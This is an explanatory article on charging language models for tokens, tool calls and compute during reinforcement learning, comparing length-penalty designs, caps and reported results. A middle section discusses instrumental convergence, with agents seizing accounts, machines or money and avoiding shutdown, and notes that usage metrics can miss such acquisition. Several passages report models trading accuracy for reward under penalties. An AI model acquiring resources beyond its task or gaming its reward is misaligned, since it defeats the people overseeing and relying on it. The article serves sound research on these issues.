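# Charging language models for compute, tokens and tool calls during reinforcement learning

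## What does it mean to charge a model for what it uses?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and work that needs tools such as web search. The score usually reflects whether the attempt succeeded. Many developers also subtract points for the resources the attempt used, so that an answer reached in 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) scores higher than the same answer reached in 8,000.

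The motive for charging a model is mostly economic, but the practice also relates to an older worry that capable AI agents will tend to gather resources whatever their goal. Charging an agent for everything it uses might make it less inclined to gain money, accounts or machines, or it might only teach it to write less. Telling these effects apart requires care about what the charge counts, which depends on how the training works.

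### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

A model is given a prompt with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem whose solution is a whole number. It attempts the problem several times, choosing its words partly at random. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the answer, is a *rollout*. A program scores each rollout 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this kind of score outcome-level, meaning that every token before the last earns zero and one number at the end covers the whole rollout.

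The best-known early example is the training run that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, and the model produced 16 rollouts for each question. The reward depended on the correctness and format of the answer. Length did not affect the reward unless a rollout reached the *hard cap* of 32,768 tokens (later 65,536), where the software cut it off. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

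Whether training reinforces a rollout depends on how it compares with the others on the same prompt. The measure of this is the *group-relative advantage*:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. In a group of 16 rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of about 3.9, but if 15 succeed, each has an advantage of about 0.26, so rare successes count for much more. If every rollout gets the same score, the group contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer was wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out.

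This example shows the effect of a charge on a made-up group of four rollouts of different lengths, two right and two wrong. Charge rates are given as reward lost per thousand tokens.

| Rollout | Answer | Tokens | Advantage, no charge | Reward at 0.05 | Advantage at 0.05 | Reward at 0.15 | Advantage at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2,000 | +1.00 | 0.90 | +1.23 | 0.70 | +1.30 |
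| B | right | 8,000 | +1.00 | 0.60 | +0.66 | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| C | wrong | 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.57 | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| D | wrong | 9,000 | −1.00 | −0.45 | −1.32 | −1.35 | −1.51 |

On correctness alone, A ties with B and C ties with D. A penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens breaks the ties. B's advantage is still positive, but only about half of A's. At 0.15, the wrong answer C scores higher than the right answer B, because B used 7,000 more tokens and the extra penalty of 1.05 exceeds the one point for correctness. C's advantage is also positive, so training would make that wrong answer slightly more likely.

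### The general form, and what developers have counted

The reward in the table has the form

reward = success − λ × amount used

When a model is charged for length, its reward becomes R′ = R − λℓ, where R is the original reward and ℓ is the length of the response. The subtracted part, λℓ, is the *cost term*, and λ is the *unit price*. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula as the common starting point. Designs used in practice often add a threshold or charge only successful rollouts.

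A small charge can still have a large effect. Suppose all four rollouts are right and use 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. Without a charge, they get equal rewards and each has an advantage of zero. With a charge, their rewards differ only because of length, and λ cancels out because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60 whether λ is 0.05 or 0.005. The same happens when every answer is wrong, and the shortest wrong answer then gets the highest advantage. Li and colleagues derive the general case, in which length affects the advantage even when the rollouts hardly differ in success. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy, which is to drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1. A filter like that would remove the all-correct group above at either value of λ.

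A *length penalty* is a cost term that counts tokens, which are the simplest thing to count. A *tool charge* counts calls to search, code execution or other tools. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) charges for calls relative to an estimate, made before training, of how many the task needs. Each call uses a third of the allowance if the estimate is three calls, but only a tenth if it is ten.

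Charging a model for money and waiting time requires putting both on the same scale as success. Su and colleagues trained an *orchestrator*, a model that divides a task and sends parts of it to other models or tools. They converted the tokens of every model involved into dollars at commercial prices, then counted both the dollars and the elapsed time against each successful rollout. Calls to larger models need no separate rule because their prices are already higher. *OrcaRouter* (2026) applies the same idea to a router, the component that decides which model should answer a request. Its default reward gives quality a weight of 1.0, cost 0.4 and delay 0.3, with further deductions for failures such as badly formatted output. Choosing these weights means deciding how much quality a dollar or a second is worth. With the defaults, a perfect answer that reaches the ceilings for both cost and delay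 scores 0.3, the same as a free, instant answer of quality 0.3.

### Why developers charge

The first reason to charge a model for what it uses is that running it costs money. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the cost of a plain language model as the price per token times the number of tokens. For an agent, it adds the costs of tools, memory and retries. A tool call adds more than its own price, because its result stays in the text that the model must process on every later turn. If an agent fetches a search result on the second turn of a twenty-turn task, the model processes that result another eighteen times. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that need tools, and judged that 82.8% contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another. If only the final answer earns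 reward, one more search can help the agent and brings no penalty.

Long rollouts also slow training, and *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives this as the reason for its length penalty. DeepSeek's run used 512 rollouts a step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total, so adding a thousand tokens to the average rollout would mean generating more than five billion extra tokens.

Outputs tend to grow when the model isn't charged for them. DeepSeek saw responses lengthen steadily and regarded this as a gain, since the longer ones contained checks and alternative approaches. Later work found some of the growth harder to justify. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that the model solved on every attempt from the start of training. Such problems produce zero advantage and so contribute nothing to the update, yet responses to them got longer on both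 training and test problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" also became more frequent over the same period. Wu and colleagues think that habits of doubt, useful on hard problems, spread to easy ones because a single model handles both. Their curves are consistent with this explanation but show only that the two increases happened together.

*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes something similar in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. As the model became more accurate, it did more checking after the correct answer had appeared. Each rollout gets a single score, so the unnecessary checks receive the same credit as the steps that found the answer.

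Findings differ somewhat on which responses grow. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a run with the still smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B in which correct responses stayed roughly the same length and wrong ones grew longer. The usual training formula can cause this by itself because it averages over a rollout's tokens. At equal advantage, each token of a 9,000-token failure is discouraged one ninth as much as each token of a 1,000-token failure. The runs used different models, and both patterns may well be real. A charge on length seems the natural remedy for surplus checking, but changing the averaging might stop wrong answers from growing without any charge.

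These reasons have little to do with safety. Wu and colleagues write about deployment costs, Su and colleagues write about cost and delay, and Yang and colleagues add sustainability and fair access. If charging also affects how agents behave towards resources they do not have, that would be a side effect of a measure developers adopted to save money.

### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

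The worry about resources comes from a separate, older literature. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2013) observes that most goals need physical and computational resources, and that having more usually allows a better outcome. An agent that picks actions for their expected results will therefore make acquiring resources a subgoal, even though nobody gave it that subgoal. In the earlier *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter as useful for almost all goals, and added that such an agent has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the *instrumental convergence* thesis. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe it as the claim that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain goals because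 those goals are useful for so many other goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their agent has a pool of resources that determines which actions it can take, and it cares only about the final state of the world. More resources can widen its choices but never narrow them, so it will acquire more unless its goals include a specific reason not to. Agents in the model trade only as long as trading yields more than taking, though some critics had expected powerful agents to prefer trade and cooperation. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved the related result that in a range of environments, most possible reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. These theorems are about idealised agents (Turner extends his to some that fall short of optimal), and they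 don't establish how closely a language model trained on mathematics problems resembles one. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model loses nothing by having more resources, and charging for them is one possible way to give it a reason not to acquire more.

### Using resources and acquiring them

Whether a charge could do that depends on whether it applies to resource use or to acquisition. *Resource use* means spending tokens, calls or compute that the task already makes available. *Acquisition* means gaining access to, or control over, resources that the task did not provide, such as accounts, credentials or machines. In terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, use is roughly allocating part of the existing pool, and acquisition is an action that makes the pool larger.

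Whether an agent is using resources or acquiring them doesn't depend on the amount. An agent that makes fifty searches with the search tool it was given is using resources, even if the searches are wasteful. So is an orchestrator that starts twenty copies of itself through an interface the developer supplied for that purpose. An agent that makes a single search with a password it found in somebody's files has acquired a resource. Some cases are unclear, such as when a task supplies a computer with internet access and its instructions don't mention signing up for free services.

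The cost terms described so far all measure use, in tokens, calls, dollars or seconds. A new account adds nothing to these totals until the agent uses it, and perhaps not even then if the developer meters only the original tools. A developer could try to penalise acquisition more directly. Turner's thesis describes a method close to this, *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Gaining control of a second machine would change that ability before the agent had run anything on it. Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, which are very different from the setting of a language model with a browser.

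An agent can use resources efficiently and still try to acquire more of them, as in Omohundro's example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has reason to make its search algorithms more efficient, because each improvement is made once and helps in every later game. It also has reason to want more computing power and money, which in Omohundro's telling leads it to break into computers and rob banks. Nobody charges the robot for anything; it economises because waste would mean fewer wins. Its processor time per game could fall every year while it took over more and more of other people's computers, and a log of processor time per game would record only the drop.

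## How do length penalties work, and how much do they save?

Length penalties are the easiest of these charges to study, because every rollout already has a token count and a mathematics benchmark can measure how much accuracy is lost when rollouts get shorter. Published designs differ mainly in what they compare a rollout's length with and whether they apply the penalty to wrong answers.

### Three designs applied to three rollouts

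One of the earliest designs, from January 2025, appears in Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. To slow the growth of responses during training, the team added a length reward that places each rollout between the shortest and the longest in its group:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Each rollout gets a length score, from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. The score always counts for a right answer, but for a wrong answer it counts only when it is negative, so wrong answers earn no bonus for being short. The total reward is the reward for correctness plus the resulting score times a weight.

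A few weeks later Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed comparing right answers only with other right answers:

reward = correct × (1 − α·σ(z))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's length exceeds the mean length of right answers to the same prompt. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) is always between 0 and 1, so a right answer can lose at most α. Wrong answers always score 0.

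The third design applies a plain linear penalty to every rollout, so the reward is correct − λ × tokens. The table shows all three designs applied to rollouts A, B and D from the earlier example, with illustrative values for the weight, α and λ.

| Rollout | Answer | Tokens | Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | Linear, 0.05 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2,000 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
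| B | right | 8,000 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| D | wrong | 9,000 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.45 |

All three designs rank A above B and B above D, but if every rollout were a tenth as long, the linear charges would shrink to a tenth and the other two columns would not change. Arora and Zanette chose a relative measure so that long reasoning on hard problems would not be penalized more than short reasoning on easy ones. The drawback is that a model that is already brief still gains by becoming briefer, because with two right answers, z is −1 for the shorter and +1 for the longer whether they differ by 6,000 tokens or by six.

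The designs also differ in whether a wrong answer can outscore a right one. Arora and Zanette's reward prevents this if α is below 1, as does the Kimi reward if the weight is below 2. The linear charge allows it, and at 0.15 per 1,000 tokens the wrong answer C outscored the right answer B.

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, maximising their reward doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can learn any response to each prompt independently, so maximising the reward puts all its probability on right answers. A real model has to reason to find the right answer, and may find it less often if it reasons less. The theorem shows that the reward doesn't favour wrong answers, but it can't be used to predict what happens to a particular model in a particular run.

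### Should wrong answers pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a problem takes about 8,000 tokens of reasoning. A linear penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.40 whether or not the model succeeds, so trying scores better on average than giving an immediate wrong answer only if the model succeeds more than 40% of the time. If the penalty applies only to correct answers and is always smaller than their reward, giving up cannot score better than trying.

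Applying the length penalty to wrong answers also makes training favour the shorter answers in a group where every answer is wrong. If the group has two wrong answers of different lengths, their advantages are +1 and −1 however close the lengths are, because the gap in reward and the standard deviation shrink together. A difference of one token therefore produces as strong a push as a difference of a thousand, and on problems the model never solves, training keeps pushing it towards shorter wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) overstates the problem by concluding that the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge. It proposes penalising length only in right answers, which sets these advantages to exactly zero.

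There is still a case for discouraging long failures. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried to reproduce a method that trains only on the eight shortest of 16 rollouts, but outputs grew longer. They suspect that discarding the long rollouts removed long failures that training would otherwise have made less likely. The Kimi rule is a compromise that penalizes a failure only if it is longer than the midpoint between the group's shortest and longest rollouts, though that midpoint falls as the whole group gets shorter.

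### How the group changes the price

The length penalty that training applies may be far from the one a developer sets. When every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight, as in the earlier example of four right rollouts. Arora and Zanette calculate the effect for their own reward. If the rewards in such a group are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, at any α. Without the division, its advantage would be α ÷ 2. When α is 0.05, that is 0.025, so the division makes the push towards brevity almost seventy times stronger.

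When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply. Their method instead subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing. Kimi Team doesn't divide either, and subtracts the group's mean reward.

Groups with a few wrong answers show a milder form of the same effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives the multiplier as 1 ÷ √(η(1 − η)), where η is the share of right answers. The multiplier is 2 when half the answers are right and about 4.1 when 15 of 16 are. The division did little harm in that paper's short runs of standard training with a one-billion-parameter model. A variant that dropped both the division and the averaging over length reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The harm seems to come from combining the division with a length penalty.

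*APR* (2026) notes that the length penalty does not cancel out in DAPO, a training method that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. But discarding the all-correct groups also removes the examples on which the model could most safely learn to be brief.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, name two faults in length penalties of this kind. They start from a linear charge that only right answers pay. Wrong answers score 0 and carry no information about length, but they still count towards the group's mean. Before any division, a right answer's advantage is

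(1 − p) − λ × (length − p × mean length of right answers)

where p is the share of right answers in the group. If 4 of 16 are right and average 6,000 tokens, the formula compares each of them with 1,500 tokens instead of 6,000. Peng and colleagues call this *dilution of the length baseline* and argue that it punishes right answers too heavily, above all on hard problems where few rollouts succeed.

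The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because two right answers differ in reward by λ times their difference in length, whatever p is. Dilution thus weakens the reinforcement of all right answers without changing how they compare with one another. A right answer gets a negative advantage only when its reward falls below the group's mean, which happens more readily on easy problems. Suppose right answers average 4,000 tokens and lose 0.05 of reward per 1,000 tokens. Training then discourages right answers longer than 5,000 tokens when 15 of 16 answers are right, but only those longer than 16,000 when 4 of 16 are right. Li and colleagues identify the same problem in their work on length inflation, in groups where nearly every answer is right.

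A large enough length penalty can also make training discourage correct answers at lower success rates. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six answers are correct and get rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20 after the penalty. This lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely.

Peng and colleagues also tested comparing right answers only with each other. This cut average length on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 3,973 to 3,248 tokens and changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the harder AIME 2025 contest it saved about 1,500 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

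The second fault is that a fixed penalty rate doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the problem. Correct answers to hard problems tend to be long, so they lose more reward. A rate low enough for hard problems may leave a lot of padding in answers to easy ones. Peng and colleagues therefore lower the penalty when few rollouts in a group succeed.

### What the penalties saved

Arora and Zanette trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training used 3,200 mathematics problems and took 100 steps, or about 20 hours. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and the AIME 2024 contest. The results below are for the larger model, with average tokens first and accuracy second.

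| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
| α = 0 (no length penalty) | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

At α = 0.2, the model used about 55% fewer tokens than before training and lost about 4.6% of its accuracy, averaging the proportional changes on the three tests. Training with α = 0, which applies no length penalty, also shortened the responses, and on MATH500 it accounts for about a third of the saving. Arora and Zanette suggest this may be because the model had never been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. The AIME results are noisy because the contest has only 30 questions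 and the model tried each one ten times, so the two-point gap there between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 is weak evidence of a real difference.

On GSM8K, training the smaller model without a penalty (α = 0) nearly doubled its responses, from 676 to 1,283 tokens, and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 85.8%. With α = 0.1, it used 688 tokens and scored 83.2%. The penalty therefore saved almost half the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Comparing the penalised model only with the original would miss both effects, because it would show a gain of about seven points with almost no change in length.

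Arora and Zanette also trained the 7B model to imitate its shortest correct answer from eight attempts at each problem. This cut AIME responses to 5,604 tokens, but accuracy fell sharply to 20.0%. One plausible reason is that the model trained only on short attempts that succeeded and never on those that failed. Reinforcement learning samples both and makes the failures less likely.

The steepest loss of accuracy comes from a simple linear penalty. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, after it had learned to solve GSM8K problems in about 78 tokens. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and every answer, right or wrong, lost 0.005 per token, so the average penalty was initially 0.39. After 30 training steps the model used 48 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 41.6%. After 50 steps it used 29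 tokens and its accuracy was 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of arithmetic problems.

The reward rose even though accuracy fell. Accuracy minus the penalty for average length was about 0.15 before training, 0.18 after 30 steps and 0.21 after 50. Writing 49 fewer tokens reduced the penalty by 0.245, more than the 0.183 drop in accuracy. On GSM-Hard, a version of the test with larger numbers, the untrained model was right 15.3% of the time and incurred an average length penalty of 0.49, so a wrong answer of a few tokens would have scored better than a typical attempt. Xie and colleagues present this run as a baseline for their own method and report only one penalty rate. The run shows what a steep penalty on every rollout can do, but a lower linear penalty might not have the same effect.

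### Charging the steps that contribute least

A penalty on total length treats every token alike, whether it helps solve the problem or repeats an earlier check. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to tell useful steps from redundant ones. They divide each rollout into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, measure the probability that the model would give the correct answer. A step's gain is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. Most steps gain almost nothing, and only 4% gain more than 0.5.

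The total charge depends on how far a rollout exceeds the median length of right answers in its group:

total charge = λ × (length − median) ÷ median

Rollouts at or below the median length receive no penalty. For longer ones, the method divides the penalty among the steps in proportion to e^(−gain/τ), where τ controls how much the gain matters. For example, if the median is 4,000 tokens and λ is 1, a right answer of 6,000 tokens receives a total penalty of 0.5. If it had two steps, with gains of 0 and 1, and τ were 1, the step with no gain would receive a penalty of 0.37 and the other 0.13. Steps also earn a reward for their gains. The penalty and the step rewards apply only to right answers, alongside the ordinary reward for being right.

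Li, Li and colleagues trained the same two DeepSeek models that Arora and Zanette used, on about 40,000 problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5B model's average response shrank from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. The 7B model's average response shrank from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%.

Their comparisons on the 1.5B model help to show where the gains came from:

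| Version | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9,775 | 47.7% |
| Penalty on the whole rollout, no step rewards | 4,251 | 48.6% |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 5,726 | 52.5% |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 4,676 | 53.4% |
| Step rewards, penalty mostly on low-gain steps | 3,486 | 53.4% |

Rewarding useful steps, with no length penalty, produced 4.8 of the 5.7 points of improvement and nearly two thirds of the token savings. Adding a penalty directed at low-gain steps used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading the penalty evenly, at the same average accuracy. On AIME 2025, however, the evenly spread penalty scored higher (25.4% against 23.3%).

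The way the method measures gain may partly explain this. A check that finds no error hardly changes the probability of the right answer, so the method gives it nearly no value, even though its result could not have been predicted. On hard problems, more of these checks may be worthwhile. Li, Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on the two AIME contests fell sharply when the weight on the step signal exceeded about 0.4, and they used 0.3 for their main results.

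### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

The step-by-step results don't show whether shorter reasoning can itself be more accurate, because the training changed more than length. Nohara and colleagues tested this more directly by training three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with different penalties at different strengths. They kept the number of training steps fixed for each model and type of task, so the resulting models differed mainly in how much they wrote.

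In most of these families, accuracy rises with average length, reaches a peak, and then levels off or falls. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens with a moderate penalty, and 19.5% using more than 12,000 with no penalty. The 1.5B model also showed a peak on programming problems. Lost training time and cut-off responses don't explain the pattern in that model, because Nohara and colleagues still found it when they compared runs with equal training time instead of equal numbers of steps, and when they doubled the response limit to 64,000 tokens.

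Their explanation is that long reasoning makes answers more scattered. When they sampled up to 64 responses per problem, the most frequent answer was right on a growing share of problems as length increased, even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or begun to fall. For example, if a long-reasoning model gives the right answer in 26 of 64 attempts and spreads the other 38 over a dozen different wrong answers, the most frequent answer is right, but a single response is right only 41% of the time. Someone who can sample many responses and take a vote may therefore prefer a model that reasons at length, while someone who reads one answer is often better off with a shorter one.

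On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy did not peak within the lengths tested. Both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest responses, the larger from 13.3% to 21.5%. Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that on the hardest problems the peak lies beyond the lengths they tried. If so, a single target length would be too long for some problems and too short for others.

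### When shortening starts to do damage

Some models write a lot of text that doesn't help them reach the answer, and a length penalty can safely remove it. Before training, Arora and Zanette's 7B model wrote more than a page to add 1 and 1, using number lines, binary arithmetic, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals. After training at α = 0.4, it answered in three sentences.

In the MATH500 results, this slack shrinks as α rises. Accuracy fell by about one point per thousand tokens saved between the original 7B model and α = 0.1, by 4.5 points per thousand between 0.1 and 0.2, and by 19 points per thousand between 0.2 and 0.4. Xie and colleagues' Llama model, which started at 78 tokens per problem, lost 18 points while saving just 49 tokens.

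The speed of the change may also matter. Arora and Zanette noticed that α = 0.4 shortened responses very quickly, and they think the model had no time to adapt. Kimi Team found that a length penalty could slow learning at the start, so it trained without one first and then applied it at constant strength. It added a separate later phase for its short-reasoning models, with the same penalty and a much lower limit on rollout length. The resulting short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, against 77.5% for the long one. The team also used other methods to shorten responses, such as averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

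Length penalties can also reduce accuracy on problems outside the training set. Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model on contest problems with a linear penalty. On AIME 2025, its responses shrank from 12,158 to 10,160 tokens and its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%. On GSM8K, which is much easier, responses shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. Training without a length penalty had raised GSM8K accuracy to 85.1%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by nine points there, compared with 1.7 on AIME. If a fixed penalty per token were too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, we would expect the larger loss on AIME. Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the reason, since it increases the penalty most where nearly every rollout succeeds. A developer who compared only the contest scores before and after training would have missed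 the loss on GSM8K.

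## Is a hard limit different from a price per token?

A developer can also shorten a model's reasoning by lowering the hard cap on tokens, without adding a penalty per token. A model that passes the cap before giving its answer loses the whole reward, whereas a linear penalty deducts the same amount for every token.

In this made-up example, the best point for the model to stop reasoning depends on whether it faces a hard limit or a price per token. Each extra thousand tokens of reasoning raises its chance of being right, but by less than the previous thousand.

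| Tokens used | Chance of being right | Expected reward, 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | Expected reward, cap at 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6,000 | 82% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 7,000 | 83% | 0.48 | 0 |

The best stopping point under the price is 4,000 tokens, because the next thousand would raise the chance of success by four points but add a five-point penalty. Under the cap it is 6,000, because extra checking carries no penalty up to that limit. If the cap were 3,000, the model would reason for longer under the price.

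The two rules differ more on very easy and very hard problems. If the model is certain of the answer after 500 tokens, the price discourages it from writing another 5,500, but the cap doesn't. If an attempt at a hard problem takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.30 under the price and zero under the cap.

Unlike a length penalty, a cap also gives every rollout in a group the same score when all are correct and below the cap, so training can't magnify trivial differences in length. But if 15 of 16 rollouts answer correctly within the cap and the other exceeds it by one token, that rollout's advantage is about −3.9.

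### Lowering the cap in stages

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, shortened three models' reasoning with a cap alone. Before scoring an output, they discarded everything past the limit, so a correct answer that came after it earned 0. The prompt also stated the limit. Because a cap far below a model's usual length can badly damage accuracy, they trained in three stages, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000 tokens. After each stage, they kept the version with the shortest outputs among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's accuracy on a validation set of older contest problems.

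The table gives accuracy and average tokens over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Cap of 2,000 from the start | Caps of 4,000, 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%; 10,355 | 56.9%; 4,650 | 57.4%; 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%; 5,914 | 61.7%; 3,429 | 63.2%; 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%; 8,763 | 82.7%; 4,824 | 82.4%; 4,494 |

The first model had learned to reason only by imitation, so ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have improved it anyway, and that gain may be why it seems to lose nothing under the cap. DeepScaleR, the same model after such training, lost 2.5 points. Lowering the cap in stages gave DeepScaleR better accuracy than starting at 2,000, but it did not help the much larger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B lost most on hard problems, falling from 78.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 but only from 95.1% to 93.8% on MATH500.

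When tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the models often exceeded the limit they had trained with. The first model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, nearly three times its final training limit. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it can still reason at length when a problem needs it. The way groups are scored may also contribute. If every rollout on a hard problem is cut off, they all get the same score and add nothing to the update, so training doesn't shorten the reasoning on that problem. A fixed penalty per token would still favour the shortest failed rollout.

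Caps compare well with more elaborate designs. Hou and colleagues also trained the first model with the Kimi k1.5 length reward, which gave an average accuracy of 56.7% with about 4,150 tokens, slightly worse than the staged cap on both counts. They report only one version of that reward, and a different weight might have closed the gap. *DLER* (2025) found that a plain cut-off matched or beat more complex penalties, and it made training faster because no rollout ran past the limit. With the paper's other training improvements in place, changing the penalty mostly moved a model along the same trade-off between length and accuracy.

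### Replacing the cliff with a slope

A hard limit can penalize good reasoning. If the software cuts a model off two steps from the right answer, the rollout scores no better than a wrong one, and training makes every token in it less likely, including those in the sound steps. *DAPO* (March 2025), a paper presenting a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, described this problem and tried two remedies on a 32-billion-parameter model.

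The first was to leave cut-off rollouts out of the update, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. But nothing then pushes the model to finish. Training makes the reasoning behind a wrong answer less likely but ignores cut-off rollouts, so the model could learn to ramble when it would otherwise answer incorrectly.

The second remedy was a penalty that grows as a rollout approaches the cap. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers −1. Length costs nothing up to 16,384 tokens, and beyond that

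penalty = (length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096

The penalty reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, still well above a wrong one. On the scale used in the example above, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this slope equals a price of about 0.12 per thousand tokens, more than twice the price used there. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The developers introduced their changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

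### Telling the model how long to think

A single cap or price, fixed during training, doesn't let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The number varied between 100 and 4,000, and the reward was

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

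Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, whether the answer is too short or too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. Wrong answers earn 0, and right answers earn 0.5 at exactly the target length, more if they are shorter and less if they are longer.

Without such training, the number in the prompt may have little effect. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a set of graduate-level science questions with a token limit stated in the prompt. When the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the model's median reasoning length rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. It stayed within the 512-token limit 1.9% of the time.

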